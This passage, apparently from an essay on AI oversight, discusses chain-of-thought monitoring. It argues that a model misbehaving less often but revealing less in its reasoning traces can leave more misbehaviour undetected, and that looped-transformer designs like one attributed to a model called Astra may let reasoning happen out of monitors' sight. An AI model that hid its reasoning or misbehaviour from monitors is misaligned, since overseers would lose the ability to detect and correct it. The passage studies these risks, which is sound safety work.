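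Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make up for less revealing traces. If a model misbehaves half as often but its traces reveal less than 60 per cent of that misbehaviour, down from 80 per cent, undetected misbehaviour rises. The fall in flags could also be partly misleading if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought.

Astra isn't good evidence that early alignment data harms monitoring. OpenAI describes the pretraining changes only in general terms and doesn't say that they included aligned traces. The model is also more capable and has a different architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation before writing anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed mainly worried that other companies would take this design further until a model's reasoning became unreadable.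 Even a model that had kept every honest habit from its early data could then do much of its reasoning where no monitor could read it.
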